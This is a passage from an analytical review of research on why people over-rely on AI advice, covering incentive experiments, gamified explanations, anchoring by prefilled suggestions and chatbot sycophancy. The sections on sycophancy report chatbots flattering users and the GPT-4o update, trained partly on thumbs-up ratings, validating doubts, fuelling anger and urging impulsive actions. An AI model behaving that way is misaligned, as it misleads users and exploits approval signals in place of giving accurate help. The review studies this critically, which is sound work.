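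Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, which stretches the word, since the answer the clerk accepts may well be right. Skipping the check is also not obviously a mistake. If only 5 cents depended on a claim, it would be sensible for everyone. But when a bad payment costs the insurer $2,000 and the clerk 5 cents, the clerk's reasonable choice is expensive for the company, and better training in how the AI works would not change that choice.

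The company could raise the stakes. At 50 cents each way, the threshold becomes 0.80 − 1/100 = 0.79, and effort hardly matters. Holstein and colleagues propose another remedy, a bonus θ (theta) for people who solve the problem themselves and get it right. It adds θ × P_H to the average value of solving, so the rule becomes:

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The effect of effort disappears when the bonus is θ = λ/P_H. For the clerk, that is 1/0.80 = 1.25 cents, which restores the threshold to 0.80. A larger bonus raises the threshold too far. At 3 cents it is 0.94, and the clerk would work through claims alone even if the AI were right 90% of the time. Setting the right bonus requires knowing how much effort each claim takes and how good each clerk is, and Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to observe.

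### Paying for independent work

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus on 180 people from Prolific, an online crowd-work site, with 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence on a four-level scale from very low to very high. They could accept the answer or go to a second screen, which hid the AI's answer, and choose a category themselves.

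The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right about half of them. The AI was right on ten that people usually struggled with and wrong on ten that people usually did well on. On the remaining ten, people and the AI did about equally well. One group received ordinary pay for right answers. The second group received less for each right answer, plus a fixed bonus for any photograph they solved correctly themselves. The third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on the 15 photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone could earn at most £1.80 on top of a £1 fee.

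| | Ordinary pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it correctly alone | none | 3p | 6p on half the photographs |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted where the AI was stronger | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted where people were stronger | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Final answers right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
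| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but mostly on photographs where the AI was stronger than people. The fixed bonus cut acceptance by 44 percentage points on those photographs and by 7 on photographs where people were stronger. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 51 points with ordinary pay, 39 with the targeted bonus and 14 with the fixed bonus. People had been fairly good at choosing when to accept, and the bonuses made them less selective.

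Their final answers did not suffer much, partly because participants who chose to solve a photograph could still use the AI's answer. They had already seen it and could enter it on the second screen to collect the bonus. Holstein and colleagues found that people chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45.4% with the fixed bonus, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 17.3% with ordinary pay. Some participants must have reached the same answer on their own, because two good judges of the same picture will often agree, and people who solve more photographs will produce more matches. But some admitted to the tactic. One would choose "to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI was right.

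Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the fixed bonus harmed it, but the evidence for either claim is much weaker than their statistics suggest. Both differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.09 and −0.10). With 60 people in each group, a difference that small normally gives a t statistic of about 0.5, and the threshold for significance is about 2. They report 5.04 for the targeted bonus. Getting that figure from such a small difference would take roughly 6,700 observations per group, but each group made only about 1,500 decisions.

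The weighting described in the paper's appendix probably explains the discrepancy. Holstein and colleagues weighted each person by n/(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of photographs completed and p is the share answered correctly, to give more influence to people with more reliable scores. A typical participant's weight is about 25/(0.64 × 0.36), or 109, and sixty such weights add up to about 6,500. The test seems to have used these weights as numbers of observations. If each person counts as one observation, the effects on overall reliance are still very large, with t statistics of about 9 and 7, but the effects on accuracy could easily be chance. That includes the most encouraging one, a rise from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus on photographs where people were stronger, for which t would be about 1.4.

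The weighting also distorts the averages by giving extra weight to people who never accepted an answer. The fixed-bonus group's overall acceptance rate of 13.0% is lower than its rate on any of the three kinds of photograph (17.7%, 29.7% and 15.4%), which could not happen with an ordinary average. A plain average of the three rates would be about 21%, still far below the 48% that the same calculation gives for ordinary pay.

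Even if the targeted bonus improved accuracy, it slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with ordinary pay and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. The targeted-bonus group also reported a higher mental workload. An employer who cared about volume could reasonably prefer ordinary pay.

The only explanation participants saw was the confidence score, with no factors, highlights or reasoning to examine. The experiment therefore shows that money can get people to work without the AI, or at least to appear to, but not that it gets them to examine the AI's reasons. A clerk with a bonus for independent work might well ignore the listed factors and go straight to the photographs of the car.

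### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both the effort of checking an explanation and the reward for being right. In five studies with 731 people, also recruited through Prolific, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes.

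Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so those who saw the route could catch the mistake by following the line, without searching for the right exit.

The first study compared easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), medium ones (25 by 25) and hard ones (50 by 50). Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The drawn route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on hard ones. This fits the cost-benefit account. People can solve an easy maze about as quickly as they can check the route, so the route saves them little work, but in a hard maze it replaces a long search.

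In the second study, the explanation described the same route in written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). On both medium and hard mazes, people who saw the directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn route. The directions contained everything needed to catch the mistake, but using them meant tracing each step by hand. People who saw them did no better or worse than people who saw no explanation, which suggests that unread reasons do not always reassure people into accepting wrong answers.

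The third study made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. One group saw the line stop where the AI hit a wall, while another saw it turn blue after the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as early evidence that people rarely agree with an AI when they know it is wrong.

Fifteen people with about three wrong answers each produced only about 45 chances to make the mistake, so seeing none would be compatible with a true rate of several per cent. The study was exploratory, and the researchers compared these participants with people recruited separately for the earlier studies. The design would also be hard to copy, because a system that can mark where its own route breaks the rules could usually have avoided that route. The result is best read as a limit on how far overreliance can fall when checking takes almost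 no effort.

In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Half of them saw the drawn route. People accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, with an estimated effect of 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), compared with 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) for the drawn route. If these figures are log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents, and about 12 times as high without the drawn route as with it.

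So a fiftyfold increase in the reward had a smaller effect than a line on the screen. Even that smaller effect may overstate the influence of money, because each person worked at both rates. One cent can feel insulting after 50, and some of the difference may come from people giving up during the badly paid half. The higher rate was also generous, since eight right answers would earn $4, as much as participants in the earlier studies received for the whole 20-minute session.

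The final study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze that also came with an explanation, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which people had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. These differences are worth about 2 cents, since 100 credits on a medium maze were worth 10 cents. They still match the pattern in the earlier studies, as people most valued the explanations that saved the most work. But someone might pay for an easier task without intending to check the AI.

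The maze results depend on conditions that real products seldom meet. A maze has one right answer, the explanations showed the AI's route perfectly, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. Vasconcelos and colleagues also disclose that they began with two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped early because the effects did not appear to be large. They suggest that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one because people skimmed for the relevant words. That is plausible, and 17 of 57 participants in one condition did mention skimming, scanning or searching. But the support for their account comes from a task they adopted after an earlier one gave disappointing results.

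Small changes to the interface also affected results in pilot tests, such as adding a progress bar, giving the AI a name, telling people whether their answers were right, or stating the AI's accuracy. The researchers chose the most neutral version of each. A commercial product would probably include several of these features, and the maze studies can't show how its users would behave.

### When more effort does not help

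A German experiment appears to show the opposite. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI gave its answer, and 97 participants also saw highlighting on the words that counted most for or against that answer. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones.

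The two groups of researchers mean different things by "hard". A large maze takes more work than a small one, but anyone who keeps going will reach a definite answer. The biographies took about the same effort to read, and the hard ones had more than one plausible answer. Zhang and colleagues measured this by how much participants disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular profession, then:

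difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the five professions are equally popular. A biography on which 60% of people agree scores 0.5. The 14 biographies the AI got wrong scored from 0.1 to 0.66.

On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlighting agreed with the AI's wrong answer less often than people who did not. Agreement rose with difficulty in both groups, but it rose faster with highlighting, and on the hardest biographies the group with highlighting agreed slightly more often. Even with highlighting, people were more likely to choose the wrong profession on easy biographies than when they had no AI.

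The evidence for the reversal is modest. The effect of highlighting varied with difficulty, but the variation was statistically significant only for agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.039), not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference within any group in how much the versions of the AI misled people. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between biographies, and with only 14 biographies, a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern. The claim that highlighting stopped helping on hard decisions is better supported than the suggestion that it made them worse.

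The effort of checking explains only part of the difference between the two experiments. Reading highlighted words is quicker than tracing a route through a large maze, but the words show only what influenced the AI, not whether its answer is right. If the AI calls someone a professor because of the words "research" and "university", a reader who can't decide between professor and physician learns little, since a physician's biography might contain both words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people facing such a case have nothing to check the AI's answer against.

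An explanation therefore has to be both easy to check and likely to expose a mistake. The formula can be adapted to show this. Suppose that checking an explanation takes effort c and reveals a wrong answer with probability q. With only two options, and leaving aside false alarms, checking is worthwhile when:

(1 − P_AI) × q × (γ + β) > c

If a clerk gains 5 cents for each claim decided correctly and loses 5 cents for each one decided wrongly, catching an AI mistake is worth 10 cents. When the AI is right 80% of the time and its explanations expose nine in ten of its mistakes, checking an explanation is worth an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 cents. If they expose only one in ten, checking is worth 0.2 cents, and a clerk who values the effort at half a cent is better off not checking.

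The route drawn on the maze took little effort to check, and checking it would almost always expose a mistake. The written directions could expose the same mistakes but took much more effort to check. Highlighted words in a hard biography were probably easy to check but unlikely to expose a mistake. The expected benefit of checking depends on the reward multiplied by the chance of exposing a mistake, so a larger reward can get people to use a laborious explanation but does little for one that can't expose mistakes.

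By the same arithmetic, clerks have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI's accuracy improves from 80% to 98%, the value of the better explanation falls from 1.8 cents to 0.18 cents. Most clerks would stop checking, but each remaining mistake would cost the insurer as much as before.

The results for easy cases are still hard to explain. A drawn route made no clear difference on easy mazes, but highlighting seemed to help on easy biographies, where Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect because people could easily decide alone. Highlighting may have helped less by saving effort than by drawing attention to a silly reason that readers would otherwise have missed. In an optional survey that 91 participants completed, how much people said they had considered the AI did not change reliably with difficulty or highlighting. If they were weighing effort against benefit, they were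 probably not very aware of it.

### What larger rewards leave unchanged

Paying people more for accurate checking has not always improved their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people to check facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini model. Their analysis covered 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Some participants could earn a bonus equal to their full hourly rate if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly. Among people working without AI help, average accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Among people who saw search results and selected evidence, the figures were 73.3% and 72.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and showing people evidence raised accuracy more than offering them the bonus did.

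The form of the bonus may partly explain the result. Someone who is right 67% of the time has only about a one-in-eight chance of judging at least 80% of 25 sentences correctly, and a little extra care would hardly change that. A payment for each right answer, as in the maze study, rewards every mistake avoided. Jain and colleagues had also told all participants why the work mattered and asked them to put quality before quantity, so those without a bonus may already have been trying hard.

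The task may matter more. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and colleagues in which performance pay improved crowd work only where extra effort led to better results. Extra effort will get almost anyone through a maze, but it may not help someone who has read the available sources on an obscure claim and still can't tell whether it is true.

People can also fail to check because they misjudge how likely the AI is to be right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents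 for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

The clearest test of the money came in an experiment with 843 people, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared beside every question.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
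| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Paying people made them more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and gave more right answers, but they were still right much less often than people who had no AI. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, about half the 27% that people reached without AI.

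Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI and money at stake were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, for an average loss of 6 cents per question. People without the AI would have lost about half a cent. A reward of 10 cents may be too small to prompt much effort, but declining to answer took no effort and would have avoided the loss.

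Their confidence probably explains why they kept answering. In an earlier version of the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI and money at stake rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people with money at stake and no AI. Answering would have been sensible for anyone who believed they had a 73% chance of being right. Weighing possible gains and losses leads to good decisions only if people estimate their chances roughly correctly, and a higher reward does not make those estimates more accurate.

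Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used questions that the AI got wrong, so their figures are weak evidence of how often people make mistakes with an ordinary assistant. The advice came without an explanation that participants could check, and the researchers did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere. Better information about the AI's accuracy might have changed behaviour more than the 10 cents did.

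Few employers would pay staff for each answer they check, but money is only one kind of benefit. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance on automated aids. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos describes cash bonuses as a stand-in for other motives, including the satisfaction of doing a task well and game-like rewards. She also suggests that "maybe we need to build" kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, since AI developers have few of them.

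## Points, badges and praise

Most products that reward their users give points, badges, ranks or congratulatory animations instead of money, and chatbots give compliments. These rewards cost a company almost nothing, so it can attach them to nearly any action. Their effect on how closely users examine AI explanations depends mainly on which actions the company rewards.

An insurer that wants its clerks to read the AI's reasons might award five points each time a clerk opens the "Why this answer?" panel. The points reinforce opening the panel, and a clerk can collect them by closing it immediately without reading. Similarly, some people in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues collected a cash bonus for "solving" photographs by copying the AI's answer. Points for closing claims quickly reinforce speed, and stopping to read an explanation lowers a clerk's score.

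Companies can accidentally reward users for agreeing with the AI, though few would intend to. When a user makes a decision, the software can compare it only with the AI's own answer, so a green tick or an instant "accuracy" score in effect rewards agreement. A streak, which counts consecutive days of use, encourages people to open the product, and they can keep it going by accepting one claim a day without reading it.

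Points for catching errors come closest to rewarding scrutiny, but they need a penalty for false alarms. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong about 20 of 100 claims. User B, the most accurate clerk, rejected 14 of those wrong answers and eight right ones. At 10 points per error caught, user B earns 140 points, while someone who rejects everything unread earns 200. If each false alarm loses 10 points, user B's total falls to 60 and the other person's falls to −600.

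In general, if a caught error earns r points, a false alarm costs k points, and p is the chance that the AI is wrong about a claim, a clerk who wants points should:

reject if p > k/(r + k)

When the stakes are equal, people should reject an answer that is more likely wrong than right. An insurer that worries more about bad payments than delays could cut the penalty for rejecting a correct answer to 2 points, and rejecting would then be the better choice whenever the chance of an error exceeded one in six. The harder problem is knowing which answers were wrong. An insurer may find out months later or never, so it would have to base the points on planted errors or on a sample of claims that an expert had reviewed.

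### Games built around explanations

No experiment appears to have tested whether badges or streaks affect how people read AI explanations. The closest research uses other elements of games.

*Gamifying XAI* (You and Zhao, 2024) compares a game version and a plain version of a chart showing how an image-recognition model grouped pictures of animals and objects ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Each picture was a dot, with one half coloured for the true label and the other for the model's guess. In the game version, users could click on a dot and ask it questions, and a language model replied in the dot's assigned personality, such as shy or irritable. The plain version came with a written tutorial instead. Ten people with little technical background took part, five with each version, and had 40 minutes to complete a set of tasks.

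The game group gave the tool a median engagement rating of 7 out of 7, and the group without the game gave it 6, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.908). Final quiz scores were also close, at 91.4% for the game group and 88.6% for the other. On questions about AI concepts, asked before and after, the game group rose from 68% to 97.5% and the other group from 60% to 92.5%, a slightly larger gain. The game group felt it had learned more about how the model represents images (a median of 6, compared with 3), but with so few people that difference could also be chance (p = 0.110).

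Some participants complained that having to talk to the dots interrupted their exploration of the chart. Others noticed that the characters gave wrong answers. One participant, who caught mistakes about "things I know", began to doubt the characters' other answers. The study can't isolate the effect of the game, because one group could ask questions and the other had only a document to read. The study also offered no points or badges, and participants didn't have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer.

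*Can You Explain That?* (2019) studied an older game that rewarded players for winning rather than for asking for explanations. About 60 people in six teams tried to identify a secret image with an AI's help, and the team with the most wins received a cash prize. Players could ask for explanations, but they lost two extra points and some time by doing so. They asked at least once in 157 of the 206 games and won 47% of those, compared with 28% of the games in which they never asked. They asked in 61% of games in the first half of play, which implies about 91% in the second half.

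Opening an explanation therefore carried a penalty in this game, whereas the insurer awarded five points for it. Players opened explanations anyway, apparently because doing so helped them win. Some of the gap in win rates may be due to differences between players, since keener or more skilful ones may have asked for explanations more often.

Points can also increase the amount of work without improving it. Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) asked people to describe images with short tags. Points, levels and a leaderboard each led people to write more tags than a group without them, but the tags were no better and people found the task no more interesting. A similar scheme for AI explanations could increase the number of opened panels in a company's logs without helping people catch more errors.

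### When a reward displaces interest

A reward may also weaken people's original reason for doing something, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. People who expect a reward for something they already enjoy come to see the reward as their reason for doing it, and they do it less when the reward stops. In the classic experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew for a promised certificate, some received the certificate as a surprise, and some received nothing. A week or two later, when the pens were available but no certificates were offered, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 18% for those who had received a surprise certificate and 17% for those who had received nothing.

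Psychologists still dispute when rewards reduce people's interest in a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments and found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task, whether the reward was for taking part, finishing or doing well. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) pooled 145 and replied that rewards reduced interest only in tasks people already found interesting, and mainly when the rewards were expected and had little to do with performance. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks.

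If rewards mainly weaken interest that people already have, points for reading AI explanations would do most harm to those who already check them from curiosity or professional pride. An insurance clerk who enjoys spotting staged accidents might stop checking when the points end. The risk is smaller for a clerk who finds the explanations tedious and so has little interest to lose. It is unclear how far this effect extends to points on a screen, since many of the experiments used money, toys or other prizes.

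Both reviews found that praise, unlike prizes, tended to increase interest. But the praise in such experiments usually followed good work, and a chatbot's praise often doesn't.

### Praise and agreement from a chatbot

Researchers call a chatbot's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. It rewards users for little more than expressing a view. A clerk who types "I think this flood claim is fine" and reads "Good instinct!" is praised for an opinion that nobody has checked.

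*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute, for example over household chores, whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

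| Estimated effect of the flattering reply, in points | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
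| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received flattery were less willing to reconsider, but they rated the advice more highly and were more eager to return. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. People who believed a reply came from an AI rated it lower but were influenced by it just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for explicit warnings.

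The comparison probably makes flattery look more attractive than it is. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would prefer almost any adviser to the second. Without a neutral chatbot, the experiment can't show whether praise raised the ratings or condemnation lowered them.

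In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one AI model. One had no special instructions, as a baseline. Two were told to flatter, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the version told to flatter strongly.

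Two hundred people then each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, they gave the accuracy-first assistant 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Neither flattering version scored reliably higher than the ordinary assistant, which already agreed with its users a great deal.

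People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. The overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). People who used the accuracy-first assistant changed their opinions no more often than anyone else. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

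In a larger experiment, extra flattery did not make a chatbot more appealing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much tax someone owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI before deciding or decided without one. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for a version instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning. People found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be due to chance.

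Although the ordinary chatbot favoured the side each person already leaned towards, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Few of the 249 experts in a separate survey had expected this. The effect almost disappeared with the more flattering version. Some of the convergence may have come from people accepting the same advice, but their accuracy also improved a little on tasks with a right answer.

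Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than compliments did. This matters for explanations because the slant comes from which reasons the AI includes. A clerk who examines every reason on the screen may still not think of the ones the AI left out.

Other studies differ on how much people want flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering and found that trust and perceived competence did not rise steadily with flattery. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which covers five studies with 3,075 people, most participants who had a choice picked the flattering AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not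 because they thought its advice was better. On balance, contradicting people seems to lower their opinion of an AI more than extra praise raises it.

None of these experiments recorded whether people checked what the AI told them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) came closer by watching 24 students repair two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student repaired one program with a chatbot that agreed with their ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, which gave the agreeable chatbot something to endorse.

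Students' repairs achieved 4.8% of the possible improvement on average with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 49.3% with the corrective one. Overreliance, such as applying a useless fix after the chatbot had endorsed a mistaken idea, took up 47.4% of their working time with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and on average they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some blamed their own questions for the difference in results. The gap was partly due to the study's design, because a separate AI model with access to the solutions had identified the student's mistakes for both chatbots. An ordinary assistant would often lack that information, even if its makers were willing to let it disagree.

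### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users' approval can also reward the model, when their ratings help to train it. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If users give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them, and those ratings become a reward signal, the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

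Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

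OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past chats. Still, the ratings are a weak signal. They record how a reply felt, because people can give a thumbs-up as soon as they have read it, before checking or acting on it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But when Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, several of them released in 2026, from 17 companies, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The average slant had not changed reliably since 2024.

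## Suggestions, defaults and completions

A suggestion often reaches people before they have formed a view, and it can shape their decision before they read any explanation. Suppose an insurance clerk opens a claim for a dented car door and finds that the AI has already entered a repair cost of $1,800. That figure becomes an anchor, a starting point that pulls the clerk's own estimate towards it. It also narrows the options, because a clerk who is wondering whether $1,800 is about right may not think of asking for a second quote. Accepting the figure takes one click, while changing it means working out a better one, typing it in and perhaps writing a note to justify it.

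Products make suggestions in several forms, and some of them come with no explanation at all.

| Form | What the user sees | What one click does | Where the explanation usually sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended decision | "Pay", with an Accept button | Turns the AI's answer into the user's decision | Beside or below the answer |
| Prefilled field | A form with the repair cost already entered | Submits that figure with the rest of the form | Behind a small icon, or nowhere |
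| Inline completion | Grey text after the cursor | Inserts the text into the user's own writing or code | Nowhere |
| Suggested reply or question | Buttons near the chat box | Sends the words as the user's message | In the AI's next answer, if anywhere |

### Recommended decisions

Researchers often measure the pull of an anchor as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

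A clerk who first thinks a repair will cost $2,000, sees the AI's figure of $3,000 and settles on $2,500 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts for anchoring. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They judged half the images in each session under time pressure. The AI's estimate influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier ones did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

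Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards advice is generally reasonable when the adviser means well and has judged independently, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The experts' estimates improved overall with the AI, but they also abandoned correct estimates for wrong ones after bad advice, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. Some reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency, since the experts judged each image on two occasions and no group judged the images twice without the AI.

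People also resist recommendations. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice.

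Participants in both experiments had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made the AI's answer easier to resist. The clerk who finds "Pay" already on the screen has not settled on an answer beforehand.

### Prefilled fields

A prefilled field makes acceptance even easier, because the user accepts the value by leaving it unchanged. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design on 2,784 people from Prolific. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

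In one study, some participants could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to find the right value and type it in. The second group rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people correct an AI less when doing so takes effort.

That is accurate but incomplete, because the participants who had to enter a value also rejected fewer of the correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

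The researchers scored the last seven tables, of which four had wrong figures and three had right ones, so:

accuracy = (4 × share of wrong figures rejected + 3 × share of right figures accepted) / 7

Accuracy rose by 2 points even though people missed more errors, so false alarms must have fallen by more than misses rose. If overreliance rose by 3 points, for example, underreliance must have fallen by nearly 9. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject anything. An insurer that loses $2,000 on a bad payment but only a few minutes on a needless query would be worse off as a result, even though its clerks were more accurate.

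One table may account for much of the fall in false alarms. About 79% of participants wrongly rejected a correct figure for the technology company BlackBerry, because judging it required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity. Someone who vaguely doubts a figure but has no better one might drop the objection when the form requires a replacement.

Participants caught most of the errors they could see (82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year). They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counted as valid, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three right figures or three wrong ones. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of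 AI accepted more wrong figures.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging would take no more effort than accepting. Their experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. Participants also had to give a verdict on every figure, which an ordinary prefilled form doesn't require.

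### Slanted completions

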